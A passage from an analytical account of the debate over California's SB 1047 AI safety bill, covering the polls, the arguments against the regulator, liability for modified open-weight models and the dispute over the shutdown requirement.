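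Only the majority on whistleblower protection fully got what it wanted in the final bill.

Some on the left at first ignored warnings about AI because they distrusted the companies. Once Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, believed the warnings, that same distrust made him want a law. Supporting such a law required less of a shift for *Jacobin*, since holding companies responsible for the risks they took fitted its existing view of capitalism.

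### What the polls measured

Supporters often said the public was on their side, and most poll results were consistent with that claim. But support ranged from 28 to 78 percent, depending largely on who conducted the poll and how they asked.

The Center for AI Safety commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI ran three polls of its own, starting in July with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics complained about its earlier questions, AIPI wrote a fourth poll with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, hired the polling company YouGov for a national survey, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

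The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, paid for a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists the poll's questions and results.

| Poll and dates (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | What respondents read | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety | 800 likely California voters | Companies must "test for safety risks" and add safeguards against "catastrophic harm", such as "creating biological weapons" | 77% for; share against not reported |
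| AIPI, 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; supporters on cyberattacks and biological weapons; opponents on "red tape" and "fear mongering" | 59–20 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Question on the bill as it then stood | 65–25 |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | A "new California state regulatory agency", fines for "small startup companies" and "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28–46 |
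| AIPI, late August | AIPI | California respondents | Safety tests and liability for "catastrophic harm" | About 70% for |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in the Binder poll, plus possible "national impacts" | 78–12 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | Protocols, audits and a "new state board"; opponents on "centralization of power"; supporters on biological weapons | 62–25 |

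The questions in the two polls with the highest support described catastrophes in detail and included no arguments against the bill. The Bold Decision question mentioned neither safety testing nor any danger from AI, but it included a warning that companies might leave California. Just before that question, respondents read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

The claim about fines for small start-ups was also misleading, since few of them could have afforded to train or fine-tune a covered model. Lovely (2024) accused the industry of deceptive tactics in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, an article in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. A push poll is designed to change opinions under the pretence of measuring them.

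AIPI was not a neutral pollster either. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, its summary of the July results, described its mission as learning how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The poll it wrote with Ball is the most reliable of the seven because Ball opposed the bill and helped to word the question. That question mentioned a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and 62 percent of respondents still supported the bill. Californians were apparently willing to accept a role for the state when they were also told its purpose.

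The polls are only partly comparable because their samples and answer options differed. Bold Decision, for example, let people choose "neutral", and 26 percent did. Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is safer. In AIPI's July poll, 74 percent supported safety measures for advanced models, but only 53 percent supported a new Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance. Much of the difference came from a rise in the share who were unsure, from 20 to 34 percent. Between the two questions, support fell from 66 to 36 percent among Republicans and from 83 to 68 percent among Democrats.

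YouGov's respondents reacted similarly to a larger public role. At first, 80 percent said that Newsom should sign the bill, in a question that offered no "not sure" option. After they read that the bill would also create a publicly owned computing centre, 72 percent said so. Support fell by 12 points among Republicans and by five among Democrats. Some who changed their minds may have objected to the cost, so the drop is not a pure measure of trust in government.

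In the AIPI (2024) cross-tabulations of the July survey, 71 percent of respondents who worked in tech supported the Frontier Model Division, compared with 51 percent of everyone else. This suggests that the technology industry was not uniformly hostile to regulators. Tech workers were probably a small part of the sample of 1,000, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The poll with Ball also told voters who was on each side. Asked to choose between the supporters, who included Musk, Hinton and Bengio, and the critics, who included Pelosi and Mayor Breed, 48 percent chose the supporters and 33 percent the critics. Support among Democrats fell from 68 percent in the first question to 50 percent, and among Republicans from 53 to 47 percent. Some Democrats may have followed politicians they trusted, but the question also included new arguments about the burden on start-ups, which could have moved people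 as well.

### Where the 66 percent came from

Supporters of the bill often cited a finding that 66 percent of voters did not trust technology companies to prioritise AI safety. In the May 2024 poll by David Binder Research that produced this figure, 25 percent said they trusted the companies and 10 percent were unsure. The firm's memo summarises the trust question without giving its wording, so it is hard to judge how much the wording influenced the answers.

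Economic Security Project Action's September press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), slightly overstated the finding. It turned 66 percent into "over two-thirds", and the distrust into doubt that companies would focus on safety "without government partnership". In the same release, Teri Olle said the new YouGov poll showed that most of the public "doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves", but YouGov had asked no question about trust.

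Two other surveys gave her claim some support. AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reported that only a small minority of Californians trusted the industry to regulate itself. AIPI had conducted that earlier survey with Encode Justice about SB 294, the bill that preceded SB 1047. A later Carnegie Endowment survey (2025) found that Californians wanted government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems and industry to help write the guidelines. Many people evidently thought that companies had useful knowledge but should not have the final say.

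None of the published poll results show whether trust was related to support for the bill. AIPI broke down its July answers by characteristics such as party, age, education and work in tech, and YouGov added income, union membership and past votes, but neither asked respondents whom they trusted. David Binder Research asked about both trust and support but reported the answers separately.

The Binder totals set only loose limits on how support for the proposal was related to distrust of the companies. If 77 percent of voters supported the proposal and 66 percent distrusted the companies, at least 43 percent must have done both, because the two shares add up to 143 percent. Support could therefore have been anywhere from 65 to 100 percent among voters who distrusted the companies, and from 32 to 100 percent among everyone else. Distrust might have made people much more likely to support the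 proposal, but support could also have been 77 percent in both groups, in which case trust would have made no difference.

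## Why did opponents distrust the regulators the bill relied on?

People who distrusted technology companies could still reject SB 1047 if they distrusted the state more. Opponents gave four reasons for that distrust, which campaign material often combined: regulators expand their authority, nobody yet knew enough to judge whether a model was safe, regulating frontier AI was the federal government's job, and large companies would turn the rules against smaller ones. Someone could hold any of these views without the others, and supporters answered each one differently.

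### A regulator that widens its remit

Dean Ball gave the fullest account of how an AI regulator might expand beyond its purpose. He was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university, published Ball's early criticism on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. Cowen also warned that new regulators look for things to regulate.

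Ball made the argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He assumed that AI would eventually threaten the incomes of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from them. He then imagined an employee of the proposed Frontier Model Division. The FBI and other agencies would handle AI catastrophes if they were common. If they were rare, the employee would have little to do except file companies' paperwork, and would want to show that the new office was useful.

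In Ball's story, many parents then start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions and legislators turn to the Division because it knows the models. The employee rereads the companies' safety certificates and decides their "reasonable assurance" is no longer convincing. A stern letter follows, then perhaps a subpoena and a lawsuit, and legislators reward the Division with more staff and wider powers.

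Ball said he worried about such a regulator "no matter how well-written or well-intentioned" the rules were, and the problem he described could arise without anyone breaking the law. He wanted the law to govern what people did with AI, an approach known as use-based regulation.

The August amendments abolished the Division, but in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* Ball argued that it survived "in all but name". He expected the state's safety guidelines to become "de facto rules" even without legal force. Under the final text, an official who wanted to stretch the phrase "unreasonable risk" might have tried this:

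1. A tutoring service that runs on a covered model draws pupils away from public schools, and the teachers' unions ask the state to act.
2. The Government Operations Agency issues guidance that developers should stop their models from giving minors detailed answers about chemistry. The Board of Frontier Models approves it.
3. The developer ignores the guidance, and its auditor, who works under the same agency's rules, records this in the annual report.
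4. The Attorney General demands the full report and claims that the model poses an unreasonable risk of helping a pupil make a chemical weapon.
5. He asks a court for an injunction, and the developer restricts the tutoring service to avoid a long lawsuit.

The final text would have made this difficult. The Attorney General would have had to connect the chemistry lessons to mass casualties or comparably severe harm, so complaints about biased teaching or falling enrolment would have been irrelevant. The bill's exclusion for publicly available information would have covered most school chemistry. The guidance would not have been binding, and civil penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat.

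But the bill set no such condition on injunctions, and a company might give in to avoid the cost and publicity of a case it would probably win. The bill put tighter limits on what the state could win in court than on what it could investigate.

Ball had also warned that the Division could lower the computing threshold for fine-tuned models until the bill covered almost any product used in education or law. He was right about the draft he read, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The final text set a minimum of $10 million, which the agency could not lower.

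No wording in the bill could have prevented the last step in Ball's scenario, in which legislators widen the regulator's powers. They could also have passed a broader law without SB 1047, though an existing agency might have made that easier. One reader who shared Ball's concerns argued that this was a reason to accept a modest law now, because after a scandal, politicians without an agency to call on would write a broader law in a panic. Another commenter on Hyperdimensional wrote that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways", since technology companies also have lobbyists and could press the Division to do nothing.

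Some supporters thought the fear was out of proportion to the bill. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, said the bill did "remarkably little" and accused opponents of a scare campaign about "Luddite bureaucrats".

Besides distrusting regulators, Ball thought the bill was premature. In August he wrote that if models were already dangerous enough, a law like SB 1047 would be one of the lightest ways to reduce the harm. He did not think they were, and he wanted evidence of that danger before the state took on new powers. He objected less to some of the bill's duties. After the veto he said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry".

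### Standards that nobody could yet write

Anthropic was much more worried about catastrophe than Ball, but it also objected to the regulator. On 23 July 2024 it sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended", meaning that it opposed the current draft (Anthropic 2024). It said there was a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk.

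Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, which still included large penalties in the July draft. It thought this might suit a mature industry but not one in which the best safety methods were still a research question. As evidence, it described its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. The company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might "simply be wrong" about what worked.

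Anthropic also feared that the Frontier Model Division might act on its "opinions or political agenda" and harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies. It proposed instead that every company spending more than $100 million on training a model be required to publish a protocol, but be free to choose its contents. Before any disaster, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or lied about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

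The company said AI developers should carry this liability, though laptop manufacturers do not, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack. A manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from planning one on a laptop.

Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's requests and rejected others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the enrolled bill |
|---|---|
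| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but the Government Operations Agency took over its guidance and gained power over audit rules |
| Restrict pre-harm enforcement | Accepted for civil penalties, but not for injunctions |
| Count a protocol's quality in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Remove checks on computing customers | Rejected |
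| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of a protocol | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

Anthropic (2024) cautiously approved the amended bill in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, saying it was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic also wrote that serious misuse of AI could come "in as little as 1-3 years".

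Anthropic described a serious and approaching danger in both letters, written four weeks apart, but by the time of the second, the bill gave officials less power to decide what safety required. The company still called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach" and urged the state not to use the law for unrelated goals. This was a milder form of Ball's worry, and Anthropic was prepared to live with the risk.

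Anthropic suggested that the industry might be ready for more prescriptive rules in two or three years, roughly when it thought serious misuse might begin. The harm could therefore come before the rules. Anthropic acknowledged this dilemma and proposed adaptable rules that would require a safety process without prescribing its contents.

Anthropic's letters do not resolve how liability would compensate the victims of a pandemic if the company responsible went bankrupt. In July Anthropic wrote that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but the public would have shared that peril. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the Division it wanted to abolish would have overseen the company.

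Others used the lack of standards to argue against the whole bill. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two of the California Democrats in Congress who opposed it, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that developers could not possibly anticipate every misuse of a model. Ball doubted that courts could apply the bill's terms predictably. He wrote that users could trick nearly every existing model into explaining a cyberattack, so a developer's liability might depend on what a judge considered "precise instructions".

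In the other Los Angeles Times piece, Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, compared the bill with the safety testing that governments require for cars, aircraft and medicines. The comparison supports testing in principle, but those industries have established tests, and Anthropic cited aerospace and cars as industries mature enough for prescriptive rules.

The sponsors' campaign answered more directly in *Setting the Record Straight*, its rebuttal to the House Democrats. It pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published detailed recommendations in July on managing the risks of these models, and that the bill did not require developers to follow them. Wiener added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law. The bill's flexibility allowed early action but left companies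 less certain of what a court would expect of them.

### A job for the federal government

OpenAI objected to California's role more than to the duties in the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that national security and competition with China called for federal rules. He argued that federal defence, intelligence and standards agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that the country would be less safe if states competed with them for the few available experts (OpenAI, 2024). He thought states should instead deal with problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring, and help to build data centres and power plants.

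The federal measures he listed were weaker than the bill he opposed. They were an executive order, voluntary commitments and bills that Congress had not passed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also described the bill as duplicating federal efforts, though Congress had not imposed comparable duties on developers.

The objection was more persuasive coming from members of Congress who had defended California's laws before. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, four days after they and six colleagues had written to Newsom. They said they had fought to stop federal law from overriding the state's privacy and clean-air rules, but in this case they thought the national interest was strong enough for California to defer to Congress.

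They also doubted that a state law on AI models would stop anyone from making a weapon. A model restricted in California could still reach Californians over the internet from elsewhere, so they wanted federal controls on the physical materials and tools needed to make weapons. They did support the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and they praised its new public reporting requirements.

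Ro Khanna, who had signed the letter to Newsom, said in his own statement that he agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed but feared that this bill would be ineffective, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported a suggestion that she opposed it because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told the public broadcaster KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

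Industry opponents cited these Democrats in arguing against the bill. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's letter and cited Pelosi, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) listed members of Congress who had asked for a veto. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had criticised the Chamber's poll, complained in *Lies and deception* on his Substack that OpenAI offered few arguments of its own.

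Wiener replied to OpenAI the same day, in his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that federal agencies should do this work.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. If California had always waited for Congress, he said, its residents would have no data privacy law. On national security, he cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense.

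Anthropic agreed with Wiener. It wrote that these risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but feared that Congress would not act in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Wiener all considered federal rules better in principle, so on this point they disagreed about whether Congress would pass them soon enough.

OpenAI also warned that companies and engineers would leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument" that the industry had used against the state's privacy law, and said moving would not help because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), had already disputed this in a letter to him on 2 August. It wrote that nothing in the text required a developer to have any connection with California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could escape the bill by moving.

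Even if a court had agreed that the text was silent, a company that sold its model to Californians would have struggled to argue that the state had no authority over it. Companies could also have stayed where they were and withheld their products from California. Lofgren had also warned of this, and a16z pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI features or models from the European Union because of its rules. Wiener's reply addressed relocation but not withholding. Withholding a product would have been expensive because California's economy is so large, so the threat may have been stronger for minor products than for a company's main model.

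### Rules that large companies could use

Venture capitalists and start-ups argued that SB 1047 would strengthen the largest AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which had a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Y Combinator organised an open letter that over 140 start-ups signed, according to From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association, on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund, asked Newsom to veto the bill (NVCA, 2024).

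Their basic argument was that fixed compliance costs would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose, for illustration, that audits, records and lawyers cost a developer $2 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $100 million model budget, but only 0.2 percent of a $1 billion one. In its letter to Wiener, a16z wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

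Start-ups would have faced these costs only if the bill covered them, and a16z's evidence for that was weaker. The firm claimed that early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but supported this by saying that many had raised more than that from investors. The bill's threshold applied to the computing used to train one model, whereas a company may spend its money on several models, salaries and other costs. The firm also argued that cheaper computing would soon bring many start-ups under the law. But as computing got cheaper, a new model of a given size would eventually cost less than $100 million to train and fall outside the law.

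The firm's objection about modified models was stronger. The July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and could have covered people who made minor changes to someone else's model. The August text largely resolved this objection.

Lofgren and Eshoo argued that companies could capture the regulator even if the bill didn't cover start-ups. Supporters often said that only a few large companies would have to comply. The two representatives saw this as a danger, because those few could influence the regulator "to protect their power". A small company that later grew large enough to be covered would have had to follow rules its established rivals had helped shape.

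The final text left some room for AI companies to influence their own regulation. Courts would have compared developers' safety protocols, so a newcomer would have been judged against the established companies' practices. The bill banned Board members from holding financial interests in regulated companies, but it reserved a seat for the AI industry.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which counts strongly against the claim that the bill was "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted that claim from a group called Freedom with AI. The a16z letter is also hard to reconcile with it, because the letter said that "nearly every major developer and investor" had raised concerns, although it also said the bill would benefit big technology companies at the expense of start-ups.

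The three companies' opposition does not refute the argument about costs. It also does not show that they would have left the regulator alone if the bill had become law, because a company that fails to stop a law still has good reason to try to influence how officials apply it.

The amendments are some evidence that a regulated company could influence the rules. Anthropic persuaded Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen the company. But Anthropic's influence weakened the bill for every developer, and it had asked for a more generous fine-tuning threshold that would have eased the burden on smaller developers further. Critics who feared capture had predicted rules too strict for start-ups. The one clear case of company influence instead moved the bill towards the weak regulator that Ball's commenter had expected.

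### Could developers have gone to jail?

The start-ups' letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (reproduced in Geek News Central, June 2024). Wiener called the claim "categorically false".

The June draft required developers to certify their safety work to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The Chamber of Progress correctly noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it, so the claim in the letter was wrong.

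a16z used more careful wording on its own campaign page, where it said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the agency could lead to jail for perjury. That was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In its August letter the firm agreed that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that the legal test was "willfulness", which includes knowledge of the facts in question. Even by this account, a developer could not have committed perjury by leaving out a danger it did not know about.

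The firm was more concerned about dangers that a developer knew about but considered remote. An officer would have had to swear to the size of possible harms and the chance that the safety protocol would fail, both matters of judgement. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might have claimed that the officer had knowingly played down the risk. A conviction would still have required proof of what the officer knew, but that was unlikely to reassure people who distrusted prosecutors.

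The firm also predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less useful. It cited research on financial disclosure in which, beyond a certain volume, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts.

Ball had also raised the threat of jail. In an article that the Chamber of Progress quoted, he imagined a hacker who uses a model to write a convincing email and steal passwords from a water treatment plant. The developer might then be investigated for perjury, which Ball compared to prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank robbery. The comparison is a good argument against making developers liable for other people's crimes, but a perjury case would have depended on whether the developer had lied to the state.

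After the August amendments, the claim about jail had no basis in the bill, and some critics acknowledged the change. The magazine Reason credited legislators with removing potential criminal charges, and the newsletter From the New World conceded in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved". The newsletter then said that the new version would only fine researchers, but by enough to bankrupt an individual or small company. However, the bill tied its fines to the cost of training models that few individuals or small companies could have afforded to build.

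## Why did many open-source developers oppose the bill?

Many people who built on open-weight models opposed SB 1047 because they thought it would stop companies from releasing them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people in the debate called these models "open source", although some came with licence restrictions that ordinary open-source software doesn't have.

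When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they ask it, or correct or delete their copies. OpenAI, by contrast, can see requests to ChatGPT, refuse them or close accounts, because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. In the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Dean Ball said Meta had "no way to surveil what people are doing" with its open models.

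Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that researchers had found this easy.

Several of the bill's duties extended to derivatives, the copies and modified versions of a covered model. A developer would have had to test how later modifications might make its model dangerous, take reasonable care that derivatives did not enable critical harm and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure that harm could be traced to the model responsible. A company that released its model's weights would have had to get nearly all of this right before release, while one that kept its model on its own servers could have kept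 working on it after launch.

Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face on 8 August, compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. The three organisations wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do, and said that making developers control their users would damage privacy. The comparison is weaker for the harms the bill covered, because a word processor doesn't teach anyone how to attack a power grid, and the bill excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

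The dispute was about future models, since the bill would not have applied to any model Meta had released by the end of July 2024. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, published that month, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Suppose Meta trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $160 million, at the invented price used earlier, and publishes the weights. Another company spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A criminal then uses that copy in a cyberattack on the electricity grid that causes $600 million of damage.

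The March draft put the bill's duties on the developer of the original model and set no point at which they passed to someone who modified it. Meta would therefore have kept those duties after another company fine-tuned its model. Any safety certification by Meta would have had to account for what others might do to the model after training, and the Attorney General could have asked why Meta had failed to foresee the fine-tuning. The company that fine-tuned the model would have had no duties under the bill, although ordinary criminal and negligence law would still have applied to it.

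Wiener later changed the bill so that someone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough became its developer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning "has no obligations under the bill". The company in this example spent far less than that, so it would still have had no duties under the final text. Meta would still have been the only developer with duties, but it would have had to answer only for a failure to take reasonable care.

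The Attorney General might have shown, for example, that Meta never tested whether fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to plan attacks. He would also have had to connect Meta's conduct to the damage. According to the summary, judges would probably have asked whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. If Meta lost, it could have had to pay damages and a civil penalty of up to $16 million for a first violation. Meta would have had a strong defence if it had tested the model thoroughly and had good reason to think the risk was low.

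The apparent drafting error in the final definition of a derivative complicates this example. The June version set no minimum cost for fine-tuned copies, but the final text set a $10 million minimum, so on a literal reading the $2 million copy is not a derivative. Meta's lawyers could have argued that the bill didn't cover the copy, and the Attorney General could have replied that Meta's original model had still "materially enabled" the attack.

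| Fine-tuning of Meta's model | Status of the copy in the final text | Who has duties under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Derivative | Meta |
| $2 million (2.5 × 10^24 operations) | Apparently meant to be a derivative, but not one on a literal reading | Meta, though it could dispute this |
| $16 million (2 × 10^25 operations) | Derivative | Meta |
| $32 million (4 × 10^25 operations) | New covered model | The company that fine-tuned it |

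Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning made someone a developer only if the fine-tuning also passed the operations threshold. Otherwise, the copy was still a derivative of the original model. People often left out the second condition when describing the rule.

Lee thought the rule on derivatives would worry Meta's lawyers most. Writing in July, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance", he said the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights. He compared Meta to a truck manufacturer that had to certify that no one would turn its trucks into bombs. He also doubted that a court would let Meta argue that its model prevented more cyberattacks than it caused. The later change to "reasonable care" made that argument easier, since judges in negligence cases often weigh a product's usefulness against its risks. Even so, a cautious company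 might still have kept its model closed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the guide, accepted that possibility. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* argued that Meta's testing would cost little compared with training, and that other developers could then modify the model without testing it. This was a good answer for people who used Meta's models, but it did less to reassure Meta, which would have remained answerable for what those people did.

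### The shutdown dispute

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for a database of labelled images that helped computers learn to recognise pictures, made the best-known case against the shutdown requirement. In her Fortune essay of 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), she wrote that every model over a certain threshold would need a "kill switch". She argued that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete, and that this would "devastate the open-source community". She also worried about computer science students, who learn by studying open-weight models.

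Legislators had largely dealt with this objection before she wrote. On 18 June, an analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee said that the bill required shutdown only for models a developer controlled, and that the open-source community could "rest easy". The bill's wording was still awkward, because it limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but didn't limit the shutdown of "a covered model" in the same way. Readers could tell that downloaded copies were exempt only if they noticed that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The enrolled bill applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives.

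Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises AI companies, told Li in an open letter that the kill-switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. He also pointed out that companies able to spend $100 million on training were "not exactly 'little-tech'". But the claim about kill switches had already spread, and the House Democrats who opposed the bill also warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around open models.

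Lawrence Lessig answered the bill's open-source critics on 30 August 2024 in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. He wrote that companies only had to be able to shut down their own software and say when they would do so. He compared this to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which does not deter makers of electrical products. He thought being able to stop a dangerous model would make open models more attractive, because a company that built a product on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself be sued.

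Lessig reassured developers that the shutdown requirement would not reach copies running on other people's computers, but if so, it could not protect those people from a dangerous copy. His claim that the bill would make open models safer and more widely used is more convincing for the testing requirements. If Meta had to test for dangerous capabilities before release, everyone who downloaded the model would benefit from the results, and a start-up could cite the tests if customers asked about safety.

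On the Lawfare podcast, Ball acknowledged that the drafters had removed the kill switch for open models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, replied that people who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning still had to be able to shut their models down. He was right about those who also passed the operations threshold, but they would only have had to stop their own training and the copies they controlled. This was probably a modest demand for a company with $32 million to spend on fine-tuning. The company's other duties, such as annual audits and legal responsibility for later derivatives, would have been harder to meet.

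Some experts still considered the requirement a serious problem. In GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"*, Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the bill seemed to assume that a developer could control derivative models. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that open-source developers could not track changes to their code or make sure that an "off switch" worked. The final text no longer required that kind of off switch, but Lemley said that complying would remain a significant burden despite the amendments. His point about tracking changes still mattered because Meta would have had to take reasonable care over copies it could not see.

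In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng quoted a duty to prevent misuse of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives" and asked how anyone could comply. He put an ellipsis after "derivatives", where the enrolled bill has the words "controlled by the developer". The Assembly committee's June summary of the duty included the same limit. Ng's criticism was stronger on protecting the model itself, since experts disagreed about how to do that against well-resourced attackers.

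Li also had an argument that didn't depend on the kill switch. Universities could not afford to train covered models in 2024, but they might be able to if the government invested much more in academic AI, as she wanted. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that coalitions of researchers and philanthropic organisations also trained large models, which helped scientists and regulators understand the technology. The final text had no exemption for non-profit research. It defined a developer as a person or "nongovernmental organization", so it might not have covered a state university, but it would have covered Stanford, which is private.

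### Trust in many users

The open-source opponents believed that safety came from letting many people examine a model, so that no single company or office had to be right. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, summarized the argument as a claim that public scrutiny helps people find and fix faults quickly, and that openness keeps political and economic power from concentrating.

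The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* said that open source had historically been the more secure approach. Mozilla and its two co-signers claimed more narrowly that researchers, campaigners and regulators could test open models more easily than closed ones. This would have made open models easier for the state to supervise, and all three organisations said they supported effective regulation. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source.

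Yann LeCun made the strongest form of the objection, writing in a July post that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). He also said that Meta, his employer, would be fine without open models, but AI start-ups would "just die" and academic research on large models would end (The Nation, 2024). Meta vice president Rob Sherman was more restrained in a June letter to Wiener, writing that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that did not exist, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing".

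Ng trusted researchers who shared their work but distrusted the regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He feared that companies hostile to open source would lobby it to raise compliance costs, which volunteers without revenue could not pay. He would have preferred to ban nonconsensual deepfake pornography and spend more on safety research. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an earlier letter to his readers, he wrote that everyone was better off if "anyone can carry out basic AI research".

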